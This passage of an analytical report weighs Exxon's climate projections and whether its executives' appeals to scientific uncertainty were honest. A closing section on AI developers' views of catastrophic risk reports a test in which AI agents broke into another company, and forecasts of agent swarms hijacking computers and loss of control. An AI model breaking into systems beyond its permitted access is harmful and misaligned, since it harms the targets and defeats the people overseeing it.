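| Average skill, the 12 from Exxon's own models | 72% | 75% |
| Average skill, 18 academic and government projections | 69% | 69% |

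News reports often quoted the finding that "63 to 83%" of Exxon's projections were accurate. The lower figure is 10 out of 16 and the higher is 10 out of 12, so the range comes partly from different ways of counting. On average, the 16 projections implied warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, compared with 0.19 ± 0.03°C for the outside projections. Supran and colleagues call Exxon's own models "especially skillful". Those models outperformed the outside ones by three to six percentage points, which is about the size of the uncertainty in the averages.

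The worst of the 16 projections is also the earliest. It was made outside Exxon and appeared in the slides for James Black's talk to Exxon's top executives. It scored −22% for warming over time and −49% for warming per unit of forcing. The projection was too high, so by the skill formula, a score of −22% means it showed about 2.2 times as much warming as occurred. An executive who believed it would have had more reason to worry than one who believed the accurate projections.

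The 1982 curve, which Exxon's planners had made themselves, had a skill score of 82% on warming over time but narrowly failed the consistency test. It had no error bars, so it had to match the measurements more closely than most of the other projections did. At least five projections with lower skill scores passed.

Exxon's scientists also predicted when human-caused warming would become distinguishable from natural variation. Ten internal reports and one published paper from 1979 to 1985 gave estimates. Supran and colleagues worked out the years from each document's wording and found a median of 2000 ± 5. In 1995, at the early edge of that range, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) announced that it had detected a human influence.

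Two other successes are less impressive. Five company studies from 1982 to 2005 imply that people could emit between 251 and 716 billion tonnes of carbon from 2015 to 2100 while keeping warming below about 2°C. A recent estimate is 442 to 651 billion tonnes. The company's range contains that estimate, but the top of the company's range is nearly three times the bottom. Supran and colleagues also credit Exxon with rejecting the idea of a coming ice age, because Black showed a graph in which carbon dioxide made the earth hotter than at any time in 150,000 years. The graph came from the climate scientist J. Murray Mitchell, and few scientists expected cooling anyway. Only about 14% of the relevant papers published between 1965 and 1977 predicted it.

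### How much of the accuracy was early foresight?

The phrase "Exxon knew" is usually about the late 1970s and early 1980s, but most of the projections are later. Grouping the scores by date gives these averages:

| Date | Projections | Where they appeared | Average skill, warming over time | Average skill, per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1982 | 4 (1 by Exxon, 3 by outsiders) | All internal | 51% | 32% |
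| 1985 | 7 (all from one type of model) | 4 internal, 3 published | 66% | 81% |
| 1994–2003 | 5 (4 from another model, 1 from the IPCC) | All published | 80% | 75% |

The earliest group has only four projections, too few for a reliable average, and the 1977 one lowers it. Without that projection, the group would average 75% and 59%. Still, the high overall scores depend heavily on work from 1985 onwards, and Exxon's planners made only one of the four earlier projections.

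The later projections were also easier to get right. In 1977, a forecast of no change was a credible alternative because scientists thought the world had been cooling for several decades. Hausfather and colleagues consider the skill of 1970s models particularly impressive for this reason. By 2003 the warming was visible, and anyone could have beaten a forecast of no change by extending the recent trend. Supran and colleagues used the same no-change baseline for every projection, so an 80% score is less of an achievement for a 2003 projection than for one from 1982.

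The 16 projections are also not 16 separate successes, because the 12 from Exxon's own work appear to come from only three models, and all 16 are compared with the same temperature record. If a volcano or a slow change in ocean currents had raised or lowered temperatures for a decade, many of the scores would have changed together.

### Right for the wrong reasons

A forecast can also be accurate because its errors cancel out. Mitchell's 1970 forecast scored 91% for warming over time, but only 41% for warming per unit of forcing. Gavin Schmidt, who worked on the Hausfather study, explains in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019) that Mitchell overestimated the climate's sensitivity but underestimated the forcing. Schmidt also calls the accuracy of J. S. Sawyer's 1972 forecast "somewhat fortuitous", although it had the best combined record of the early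 forecasts.

Hausfather and colleagues think the same kind of cancellation helped several other forecasts from the 1970s. The forecasters left out the delay in warming caused by the oceans, which made the projected warming too large, but this was offset by their omission of other greenhouse gases. Exxon's 1982 curve has a similar pair of scores, 82% for warming over time and 37% for warming per unit of forcing. It applied the full eventual warming of about 3°C per doubling of carbon dioxide, which is too much for the first few decades. The same two errors probably explain part of its close fit to the temperature record.

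Hausfather and colleagues scored the geochemist Wallace Broecker's well-known 1975 forecast at 85% for warming over time. Broecker had suggested that a natural cooling was hiding the effect of carbon dioxide and would soon end. He later reviewed the forecast in a paper whose title gives his conclusion, *When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons* (Broecker, 2017).

The economist Ross McKitrick (2020) called the Hausfather study "interesting and valuable" but disputed parts of its regression analysis and questioned whether the old models had matched the measurements for the right reasons. He was writing three years before the Exxon study, but any fault he found in the calculation would affect that study too, because Supran and colleagues reused the calculation.

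Even so, different kinds of models, built by different people, gave roughly the right warming over several decades, and the best explanation is the physics they shared rather than luck. Chance matters more for any single curve, including the 1982 one that made Exxon's forecasts famous.

### Does a good forecast show that its author was sure?

Supran and his coauthors have drawn strong conclusions from these results. Oreskes called the study "the smoking gun, the proof" in an interview with the Harvard Gazette (2023). Supran told the Senate Budget Committee that their research had "statistically proven" that Exxon's scientists predicted warming with "shocking skill and accuracy". Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes (2023) wrote in a conference abstract that by the 1980s the company "already knew how much global warming" its products were likely to cause.

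Supran's statement to the Senate is about accuracy, which the statistics do support. The claim in the abstract is about knowledge, and a good skill score can't establish it. (The projections were also of warming from the whole world's emissions, of which Exxon's products caused only a part.)

Two scientists at Exxon in 1982 could have drawn the same projection with different levels of confidence. One might have been 95% sure that warming would be close to 0.20°C per decade, while the other thought 0.20°C was the best single guess but 0.10°C and 0.30°C were quite possible. If the world then warmed by about 0.19°C per decade, both projections would get the same excellent score, so the score wouldn't help us tell which scientist had made the projection.

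A projection's score also depends on what happened after the scientists wrote their memos. Suppose the world had warmed by only 0.10°C per decade, as it might have if climate sensitivity were near 1.5°C, the bottom of the range that Exxon's staff accepted. A projection of 0.20°C per decade would then have scored zero, though the memos and the beliefs of the people who wrote them would have been the same. If we say that the scientists knew in the actual case but not in this one, the difference can only be that their estimate turned out to be true. Treating that as evidence of their confidence is hindsight bias.

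Accurate projections are some evidence that Exxon's scientists had good grounds, because sound methods produce accurate forecasts more often than unsound ones. But the memos cite the research the scientists relied on, so readers can check those grounds directly. Once readers know that Exxon's staff were using the National Research Council's estimate, they learn little more about the grounds from the accuracy score.

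A projection's accuracy also doesn't establish who at Exxon knew about it. The seven memos went to colleagues or managers, but not all of them went to senior ones. A company scientist's 2003 paper in an academic journal is good evidence of what he thought, but it doesn't show that any executive had read it.

### The two kinds of uncertainty

Supran and colleagues write that Exxon's scientists "did not particularly emphasize uncertainty", and that the "level of uncertainty" in their projections was ±21%, similar to the ±16% for outside scientists. Many readers will take this to mean that Exxon's scientists thought their forecasts might be wrong by about a fifth.

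The ±21% is twice the standard error of the mean, which measures how precisely one can calculate the average of the 16 projections. It also gives the ±0.04 in the average of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade. If a hundred scientists each estimated climate sensitivity at 3 ± 1.5°C, their average would be exactly 3°C and its standard error would be zero, even though each thought the answer might be 50% higher or lower. Adding more projections of the same kind reduces the standard error without making anyone more confident.

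The projections differed from each other much more than "±21%" suggests. The standard error is half of 21%, and multiplying it by the square root of 16 gives a standard deviation of about 40%. Some of this spread comes from the high and low scenarios for carbon dioxide.

The range in the scientists' memos, 3.0 ± 1.5°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, is a better guide to what they believed. That is an uncertainty of ±50%, and it may understate how unsure they were about the warming by a particular year, because they also didn't know how fast emissions would grow or how long the oceans would delay the effect. But they attached no probability to the range, so they may have been nearly certain that it contained the true value.

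Supran and colleagues also found no document in which company scientists suggested that human-caused warming would not occur, and this finding doesn't depend on the ±21%. It agrees with the range in the memos and is the study's best evidence of what Exxon's scientists were sure of. The skill score concerns the rate of warming, about which they were much less confident.

### The critics and the authors' interests

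Mandi Risko was one of several critics quoted in Cowboy State Daily's *Professor Says Flawed 'Exxon Knew' Study Designed To Make Money Off Litigation* (2023). Risko, a spokesperson for Energy in Depth, an outreach project of the American oil and gas industry, said that the study used hindsight and showed "that Exxon wasn't really sure". She is right that hindsight makes the projections look more certain than they were. But Exxon's scientists expressed little doubt that the world would warm. They were unsure how much it would warm.

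Rob Bradley, who runs a free-market energy blog, said that Exxon's early research was "buried and forgotten" because it wasn't important at the time. That is hard to reconcile with Black's briefing of the company's most senior committee, or with a primer that circulated widely among managers. Bradley's better point is that campaigners treat the research as more certain than anything in climate science was at the time.

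Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, objected that the models were public, so they can't show that Exxon had secret knowledge. Half the projections did appear in peer-reviewed publications, including one in an IPCC report with more than a hundred lead authors. At least some of the internal projections also repeated outside work. Like ExxonMobil's own defence, the objection addresses the charge that Exxon hid a discovery, but not that it misled the public. If anything, misleading the public is harder to excuse when the research is easy to access.

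The critics also questioned the motives of Supran and Oreskes. Both have supported campaigns urging investors to sell shares in fossil fuel companies. They have also briefed lawyers and helped write submissions in climate lawsuits without pay. A grant from the Rockefeller Family Fund supported Supran, and Harvard faculty funds supported Oreskes. In 2016 Supran urged engineers to be the kind "that engineers Exxon out of business". Oreskes was once a paid consultant to Sher Edling, a law firm that represents cities and states suing oil companies. The firm told Scientific American that it had paid her for three and a half hours of work in 2017 and that she had not worked for it since.

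They disclosed the funding and the legal work in the study and wrote that Sher Edling had no part in it. These interests are a reason to check the work, just as Ronald Fisher's payments from the tobacco industry are a reason to check his. Checking is fairly easy because Supran and colleagues have published their data and code, and they took both the method and the temperature records from other scientists. Their interests are more likely to have affected how they described the results, such as by calling a standard error the "level of uncertainty", than the scores themselves.

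### "As much as academic and government scientists knew"

The best reply to the objection that accuracy isn't knowledge is that the study's main claim is a comparison. Supran and colleagues conclude that Exxon "knew as much as academic and government scientists knew". That can be true even if nobody at Exxon was certain, as long as their understanding matched that of outside scientists at the time.

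The evidence for this is good. Exxon's average projection was within 0.01°C per decade of the outside average, and the skill scores were nearly the same. Some similarity was inevitable, because company scientists copied four of Exxon's 16 projections from outsiders and worked with academics on 11 more. Two of the 18 outside projections are also among Exxon's 16, though leaving them out makes almost no difference. This overlap makes Exxon's results weak independent confirmation of the outside ones, but it supports the comparison, because company scientists who helped write the scientific literature almost certainly knew what it said.

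By this comparison, Exxon's scientists knew as much as outsiders did in 1982, but no more. They shared the outsiders' doubts about the size of the warming, so it is fair to say Exxon knew that the world would warm, but not that it knew by how much.

ExxonMobil hardly disputes the comparison. Fortune (2023) reported the company's reply that its understanding had evolved and that critics were misreading its earlier research. Its spokesperson Todd Spitler told Scientific American that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong, and that the company's understanding "has developed along with that of the broader scientific community". He added that its climate research had led to nearly 150 papers, including more than 50 peer-reviewed publications that the public could read.

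David Bookbinder, a lawyer for Colorado communities that are suing the industry, said the study shifts the argument from whether Exxon knew that warming was real to whether it was making the same predictions internally as the scientists it disparaged in public. Spitler's defence helps him, because if ExxonMobil's understanding kept pace with outside science, the company can't defend its public doubts by saying that its own scientists were less convinced than outside scientists.

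## Was Exxon's appeal to scientific uncertainty honest?

ExxonMobil says that its staff's memos from 1977 to 1982 were tentative and reflected doubts that scientists everywhere shared, and the memos largely support this. The company also denies that it misrepresented its research when it told the public, from the late 1980s onwards, that climate science was uncertain. Doubts that were reasonable in 1982 were not necessarily still reasonable in 2000, so to judge this denial, one has to compare each public statement with the science of that year.

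### The defence of the early memos

Alan Jeffers, an Exxon spokesman, said it was "not a credible thesis" that the company had "definitive knowledge" of human-caused climate change before the world's scientists did, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pressure on Exxon Over Climate Change Intensifies With New Documents*. He was right about that, because Exxon's staff took their main estimate of warming from outside scientists, and their memos are full of hedges.

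Anderson, the company's lawyer, shows that its accusers left out some of these hedges. The attorney general of Massachusetts quoted Henry Shaw's statement in a 1984 presentation that people could avoid the problem by "sharply curtailing" fossil fuel use. She left out his statements that the general consensus was that society had enough time to adapt, and that the time scale for a catastrophe "is measured in centuries". Shaw was reporting outside opinion here too, since he cited studies by the Environmental Protection Agency, the National Academy of Sciences and MIT.

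Critics often present the 1979 study by the summer intern, Steve Knisely, as Exxon's own view. Bradley (2025), in *“Exxon Knew” as Historical Fallacy (Part I)*, objects that the study never became company policy and that it ignored sulphur dioxide, a pollutant that cools the earth by reflecting sunlight. Both objections are correct, but the case against Exxon doesn't depend on Knisely, because James Black briefed Exxon's most senior committee and the 1982 primer went to managers across the company. Bradley is wrong that global cooling was "the bigger concern back then", since few climate scientists at the time expected cooling.

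Exxon also published its research. Supran and Oreskes found that 83% of the company's peer-reviewed papers acknowledged that climate change was real and human-caused. They accept ExxonMobil's claim that its researchers "mirrored global understanding" as a description of the papers and internal documents. The company and its best-known critics therefore disagree less about the early memos than their rhetoric suggests.

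Shaw and McCall wrote in 1980 that most scientists expected no general consensus until they could detect a temperature increase above natural fluctuations. Anderson quotes this in Exxon's favour as evidence of doubt in 1980, which it is. But Shaw and McCall also identified what would end the doubt, which makes Exxon's later position harder to defend.

### "Emphasize the uncertainty"

In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that the greenhouse effect had begun to warm the world. The United Nations set up the IPCC the same year. That August, an Exxon public affairs manager drafted a memo on the company's position, which was to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect.

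Truthout's *New Documents Expose Exxon’s Attempt to Suppress Damning Climate Evidence*, a 2026 advocacy article, quotes this line and says the aim was to prevent the "development of nonfossil fuel resources". The memo warned more narrowly that exaggerating the greenhouse effect could lead to "noneconomic development" of those resources, and it also recommended a balanced scientific approach. Objecting to uneconomic alternatives serves an oil company's interests, but it isn't lying.

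In 1988 the memo's advice to emphasise uncertainty was also compatible with the science, because many climate scientists thought Hansen had spoken too soon. The advice was flawed because it settled the emphasis in advance. Someone who wants to inform the public emphasises uncertainty when the evidence is weak and stops when it becomes strong. The memo gave no date or finding after which Exxon's staff should change the message.

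Exxon's leading climate researcher, Brian Flannery, was soon emphasising uncertainty too. *Exxon Sowed Doubt About Climate Science for Decades by Stressing Uncertainty* (Hasemyer and Cushman, 2015) reports that he attended the final drafting session of the IPCC's first report in 1990 as an observer, that he challenged both its certainty and its call for deep cuts in emissions, and that none of the other scientists agreed with him. The account comes from Jeremy Leggett, an opponent of Exxon who was then working for Greenpeace. The IPCC said it was certain that continued emissions would warm the world, but it did not say that anyone had yet detected the human contribution. In 1982, Exxon's Roger Cohen had described a "clear scientific consensus" that doubling carbon dioxide would cause substantial warming, so Flannery was objecting to something quite close to his own company's earlier summary.

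In 1991 the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the government climate scientist Michael MacCracken for a plain-English paper on the uncertainties. He refused, calling the task "fruitless". Exxon was influential in the institute, but that doesn't show it was behind the request.

Staff inside Exxon continued to take the risk seriously. According to Hasemyer and Cushman, an internal review of the company's environmental record from the early 1990s stated that "current scientific understanding demonstrates the potential for climate change to produce serious impacts". Truthout describes a 1992 paper on how thinner ice would affect drilling in the Beaufort Sea, north of Alaska and Canada. The paper concluded that operations there would become easier and cheaper if ice conditions became less severe "as predicted". This shows that people at Exxon thought the predictions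 credible enough to plan around. It doesn't prove that Exxon knew what was coming, as campaigners claim, because a company with expensive equipment in the Arctic would want such a study even if it thought the chance of much thinner ice was only 30%.

### What the chief executives said

Lee Raymond ran Exxon, and then ExxonMobil, from 1993 to 2005, and Rex Tillerson succeeded him. The table compares some of their statements, and one advertisement, with what the IPCC and other scientists had concluded by the time each appeared. The last column is a judgement.

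| Date and speaker | Claim | Outside science at the time | Was the doubt fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996, Raymond | The evidence is "inconclusive" as to whether people significantly affect the climate | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence (IPCC, 1995) | Barely, and only with the IPCC's finding alongside it |
| 1997, Raymond | "The earth is cooler today than it was 20 years ago" | Surface thermometers showed clear warming | No |
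| 2000, ExxonMobil advertisement | Climate science is "unsettled" | As in 1995, with stronger evidence accumulating | About the size of warming, but not about whether people had any influence |
| 2012, Tillerson | More carbon dioxide will "have a warming impact", but its size is very hard to predict | A doubling would probably cause 2 to 4.5°C of warming (IPCC, 2007) | Yes |
| 2013, Tillerson | It is uncertain "what the principal drivers of climate change are" | Greenhouse gases very likely caused most of the warming since 1950, a probability above 90% (IPCC, 2007) | No |

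Raymond's 1996 statement, from a speech in Detroit, is the hardest to judge. The IPCC had worded its finding cautiously, and an influence can be discernible without being significant. But his audience would not have learned from him that the main scientific body had just announced a human influence. Exxon's chairman was still calling the evidence inconclusive after scientists had made the detection that, according to Shaw and McCall, most of them were waiting for.

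Raymond went further in Beijing in October 1997, claiming that the earth had cooled. This was two months before governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding limits on emissions. His claim may have come from satellite estimates of temperatures higher in the atmosphere, which showed a slight cooling since 1979 until researchers found an error in 1998. That would explain how he could believe it, but he was talking about the earth as a whole, and temperature records up to 1996 already showed that the surface was warmer than in the late 1970s. Those records are the proper test of his claim. Hasemyer and Cushman instead cite climate agencies' declaration that 1997 was the warmest year ever measured, which came only after the year had ended.

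In Beijing, Raymond also mocked the climate models. He said that in 1990 they had predicted two to five degrees of warming by 2100 and now predicted one to three, and he asked, "Where to next year?" His figures were roughly right, but the IPCC had lowered its projection largely because it expected lower emissions and had added the cooling effect of sulphate pollution, the factor Bradley accuses Knisely of ignoring. The IPCC's estimate of climate sensitivity was still the range Exxon's own staff had used in 1982.

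Another of his claims was defensible but misleading. He said it was "highly unlikely" that starting policies twenty years later would significantly affect temperatures in the middle of the next century. This may well have been true, since the oceans delay warming and the benefit of lower emissions builds up slowly. But the same delay means much of the harm from waiting comes after mid-century. Cohen had made a similar point in 1981, warning that a forecast for 2030 could be too reassuring about what would follow.

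ExxonMobil's advertisement "Unsettled Science" ran in major newspapers in the spring of 2000. Lloyd Keigwin, whose data it used, complained that it wrongly implied his work supported the idea that warming was just a natural cycle. A few weeks after George W. Bush took office in 2001, the company's chief lobbyist, Randy Randol, sent the White House a memo asking it to keep MacCracken and three colleagues away from decisions about the IPCC. He proposed that John Christy and Richard Lindzen take part instead. Both were climate scientists with real objections to the consensus, so Randol did not have to invent any doubt. But if the government had followed his advice, two dissenters would have shaped America's contribution to a report meant to represent the whole field.

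The following year, Flannery wrote to the president's incoming science adviser and enclosed a paper that accused the IPCC of playing down uncertainty. By then an IPCC report had concluded that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years. In 2006 Britain's Royal Society called Exxon's statements about that report "very misleading".

Tillerson's 2012 remark at the Council on Foreign Relations is close to what Exxon's scientists had said thirty years earlier. In March 2013, in a television interview with Charlie Rose, he expressed doubt about what was driving climate change. The science had not weakened in the nine months between the two statements. Six months after the interview, the IPCC raised to at least 95% its confidence that human influence was the dominant cause of the warming since 1950.

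### The quarrel over the advertisements

The best-known evidence of a gap between what the company said internally and what it said publicly is Supran and Oreskes' comparison of internal documents with newspaper advertisements. Swarup (2020), ExxonMobil's vice president for research and development, disputed the comparison in the same journal, in *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*. He alleged "at least two methodological flaws", according to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*.

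Swarup also objected to the sample size, saying the study covered less than 3% of the available advertisements in the *New York Times*. Supran and Oreskes (2020) respond in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* that most of the advertisements were about other subjects, and that at most 4% took any position on global warming. They then examined 1,448 advertisements one by one, including those Swarup said they had missed, and report that the result became stronger. This answers the objection, because advertisements on other subjects don't show what the company said about climate.

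His complaint about mixing up two companies is better, since many of the advertisements expressing doubt were Mobil's. Supran and Oreskes answer that they labelled each advertisement with the company that placed it, and that the merged company inherited responsibility for both. But inheriting legal and moral responsibility doesn't mean that Mobil's advertising staff in 1997 knew what Exxon's scientists believed in 1982.

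Evidence of what Mobil knew has to come from Mobil's own documents, and the reply provides one, a 1983 status report. The report said that if the theories were right, doubling carbon dioxide could warm the world by 1.7 to 3.3°C and raise sea level by 15 to 20 feet. It also noted "considerable scientific uncertainty" and warned that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels.

A later pair of documents makes a stronger case. In 1995 Mobil helped write a primer for the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that lobbied against limits on emissions. The primer said that contrarian theories "do not offer convincing arguments" against the conventional account of warming. Two years later, a Mobil advertisement said it was still unknown how much human greenhouse gas emissions might be contributing to global warming. Both documents involve Mobil and they are only two years apart,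 so comparing them avoids the main weaknesses of the larger study.

Swarup also relied on a critical review of Supran and Oreskes's study by Kimberly Neuendorf, a content analysis expert whose work they had cited. The American Spectator's *The #ExxonKnew Climate Change Smear Campaign* quotes her view that the study "lacks reliability, validity, objectivity, generalizability, and replicability". Swarup said that she wrote the review at ExxonMobil's request, but he should also have disclosed that the company had paid her and wanted it for its defence in lawsuits. Her criticisms could still be right, even though ExxonMobil paid her and no journal published the review.

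Her concern about reliability is partly justified, because people who expect an advertisement to express doubt may read doubt into it. In the original study, 26 advertisements took a position on whether warming was real and human-caused, and Supran and Oreskes classified 21 of them as mainly doubtful. Another reader would have to reclassify eight of those 21 for the doubtful ones to no longer be a majority, which is possible but unlikely given how plainly some of them were worded.

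Supran and Oreskes also overreach when they write that Swarup "does not deny" that the companies knew early on that their products could cause dangerous warming. He may have chosen to argue only about the method, so his silence is not an admission.

### What the courts have and haven't decided

ExxonMobil sometimes cites its courtroom victories as proof that it told the truth about climate change, but its December 2019 victory over the New York attorney general doesn't settle whether it misled the public about the science. Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of New York v. Exxon Mobil Corporation* lists the state's case as unsuccessful. The state had accused ExxonMobil of telling investors that it planned for a certain future cost of carbon emissions while using lower figures internally. Justice Barry Ostrager found that the state hadn't proved that the company misled investors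 about this, and he wrote that it was "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case".

A federal trial in Texas in 2026 was also about investors. *How Exxon Attys Beat A 10-Year-Old Securities Class Action* (Brewer, 2026) reports that ExxonMobil's lawyer promised jurors they would hear no evidence that an executive had lied or pressured subordinates to mislead investors in the company's financial statements. ExxonMobil won, but a jury can find a company's financial statements honest without considering what its chairman said in Beijing in 1997.

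The Massachusetts lawsuit, filed in October 2019, addresses the question more directly. It alleges that ExxonMobil deceived consumers as well as investors. In 2022 the state's highest court ruled that a law protecting people who petition the government could not block the attorney general's case. ExxonMobil had argued that it made the statements to influence policymakers and the public on energy policy. That argument concerns the right to lobby and has little bearing on whether the statements were accurate. In late October 2026, the Climate Litigation Database's entry for *Commonwealth v. Exxon Mobil Corp* showed no trial and no ruling on whether the company had deceived anyone.

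Lawyers were still questioning witnesses in May 2026, when ExxonMobil accused a state lawyer of showing one of them an altered photograph (Muyskens, 2026, *Exxon Seeks Sanctions Over 'Altered' Photo From Mass. AG*). Another witness, the company scientist Joseph Weissman, had worked on making fuel from algae. A press release had presented this fuel as a climate solution the company would soon produce at scale. Weissman testified that the release's claims were "patently false. And I told them so." His testimony is about a supposed remedy rather than the danger, but it is more direct evidence than most of the memos because he says he told the company that a public statement was untrue. The state's filings contain other new documents about the company's internal deliberations (Kusnetz, 2026, *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil*).

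Connecticut has brought a similar deception case against Exxon. A judge refused to strike it out in November 2025, so the state could start demanding documents (Center for Climate Integrity, 2025, *Connecticut is closer than ever to putting Exxon on trial*).

The Supreme Court heard *Suncor v. Boulder County* on 5 October 2026. Boulder is suing the oil companies ExxonMobil and Suncor for the local costs of climate change, which it blames partly on deceptive marketing. The justices are considering whether federal law bars such state-law claims, and whether they can hear the case yet. The highest courts of Colorado and Hawaii have let such suits proceed, while Maryland's highest court and a federal appeals court have held that federal law bars them, according to National Law Review's *Future of Climate Liability Litigation Up in the Air in Suncor*.

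Justice Samuel Alito is not taking part, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*, and a tie among the other eight justices would let Boulder's suit continue. The decision was still pending on 20 November, when *How 3 Pending Cases May Reshape State GHG Liability Rules* (Andrée, Christensen and Paul, 2026) called it "forthcoming". A ruling for the companies could end many of the nearly 60 suits that states and local governments have brought since 2017. It might affect Massachusetts' suit less, because a federal judge found in 2020 that the state's complaint concerned deception under state law and was far from any distinctively federal interest. Neither outcome will settle whether anyone lied, because the Court is deciding which law applies.

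### Did the doubters believe what they said?

Exxon's appeal to uncertainty was a lie only if the people making it believed it was false. That is harder to show because some of the people who had explained global warming to Exxon's managers later became doubters themselves. In 1985 Flannery co-wrote a chapter for the Energy Department that projected up to 6°C of warming by the end of the 21st century unless people curbed emissions. Five years later he was disputing the IPCC's certainty. Cohen, whose 1981 memo warned of possible catastrophe, also became a public sceptic. In the late 2000s, after retiring, he said he had thought the case for dangerous warming was strong until he studied it in detail.

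Cohen no longer had a job at Exxon to protect, so he was probably sincere. Flannery's change of mind looks more convenient, because the outside evidence hadn't weakened between 1985 and 1990, but his employer had decided to emphasise uncertainty. He may still have been sincere, since people often come to believe what their work requires. If Exxon's leading climate researcher had sincerely become doubtful, Raymond could have been repeating what he had heard from an expert he trusted, which makes a deliberate lie harder to prove.

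But a later change of mind doesn't alter what these men told managers in the early 1980s, and sincerity excuses less than it seems to. Raymond said that the evidence was inconclusive, when he could have said that most specialists saw a human influence and that he disagreed with them. His statement was a claim about the state of the science, and his own doubts couldn't make it accurate. The same goes for his claim that the earth had cooled, which climate scientists he employed could have checked in an afternoon. Since 1889, English courts have treated a false statement as fraud if the speaker was reckless about whether it was true, so "he believed it" is not always a complete answer even in law.

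The defence therefore holds for 1977 to 1982, when Exxon's staff reported real doubts, published much of their work and knew no more than outside scientists. It partly holds from then until 1995. During those years, people could reasonably doubt that anyone had detected a human influence on the climate, but not that adding carbon dioxide would warm the world. After 1995, the defence fails for every statement that left people thinking human influence was an open question.

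Exxon could honestly have kept emphasising uncertainty, because the size of the warming remained very uncertain. In 2013 the IPCC put the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 4.5°C, the same range that Jules Charney's panel had given in 1979. Tillerson's 2012 remark was about that uncertainty. But Raymond in his speeches, and Tillerson in an interview a year later, presented real doubt about how much the world would warm as doubt about whether people were warming it.

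## What do AI developers believe about catastrophic risk and their own safeguards?

The heads of the leading AI companies often warn the public about their own products, whereas Exxon's chief executives told the public less about the danger than its scientists had told its managers. In an interview that CBS broadcast in November 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said AI companies could end up like the cigarette makers if they knew of dangers and didn't talk about them. Most of the evidence about what developers believe comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

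AI developers' warnings mix two claims. One is that advanced AI may cause a catastrophe, at worst human extinction. The other is that today's safety methods will not be good enough for the systems that developers are planning. A developer can believe either claim without the other. One that trusts its own safeguards may still expect a careless rival to cause a disaster, and one that expects its safeguards to fail may think it will notice the failure in time and stop.

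### How likely do they think a catastrophe is?

In January 2026, Amodei warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-scale damage unless people intervened quickly, according to Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026). In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) listed the risks as losing control of AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. His most specific forecast was about AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

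OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023 that AI could "cause grievous harm to the world" (*Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, New York Times report, reprinted in The Straits Times). By September 2026 he was saying that models were becoming "superhuman" in some capabilities and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, Axios, 2026).

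Wording like this doesn't reveal a probability, and few leaders state one. The Russian news site Holod (2025), summarising an American article, reported that Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 20%, and that Amodei put it at 10 to 25%. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, called the chance fairly high. Amodei's figure goes back to a 2023 interview, where he was talking about something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation. That includes disasters most people would survive, so the probability he gives to extinction may be lower.

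Safety staff became much more outspoken in September 2026. On the 8th, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, added that human extinction, or something similarly bad, "could happen in the next few years". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes all three.

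Of the three, only Hubinger gave a number, and "above 10%" could mean 11% or 60%. But he was estimating the chance that everybody dies within ten years, a more specific claim than his chief executive's, and he didn't have to make it in public.

### "With the right choices, we can make them very small"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that AI development is a roll of the dice with "some fixed, random probability of disaster". He argued that the risks depend on what companies and governments do, and that the right choices can make them very small.

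This sounds inconsistent with 10 to 25%, but both can be true. Let *g* be the chance that companies and governments make the right choices, *r₁* the risk of catastrophe if they do, and *r₂* the risk if they don't. The overall risk is

*P* = *g* × *r₁* + (1 − *g*) × *r₂*.

Suppose someone puts *g* at 50%, *r₁* at 2% and *r₂* at 40% (the numbers are invented). The overall risk is then 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 40%, or 21%. This person can truthfully say both that the risk can be very small and that it is about one in five.

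The small number is useful to someone deciding how to build AI, but people who have no say in that decision need the large one, because it includes the chance that the companies get it wrong. Amodei's November essay gives only the reassuring part of the calculation, although he also wrote that this was the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and that developers need to slow down.

### Do they think their safeguards will be good enough?

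Developers are more definite about the state of their safety methods than about the risk of extinction. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was "not clearly on track" to solve it. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities in nearly every field. Hubinger gave no probability here, but he was describing his own field at his own company, which he is about as well placed to know as anybody.

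Amodei wrote in November that he believed it was possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Hubinger's statement is consistent with this, because something can be possible before anyone has a plan for doing it. But Amodei's sentence would reassure readers more than Hubinger's, and the difference matters if companies build superintelligence before anyone has a plan.

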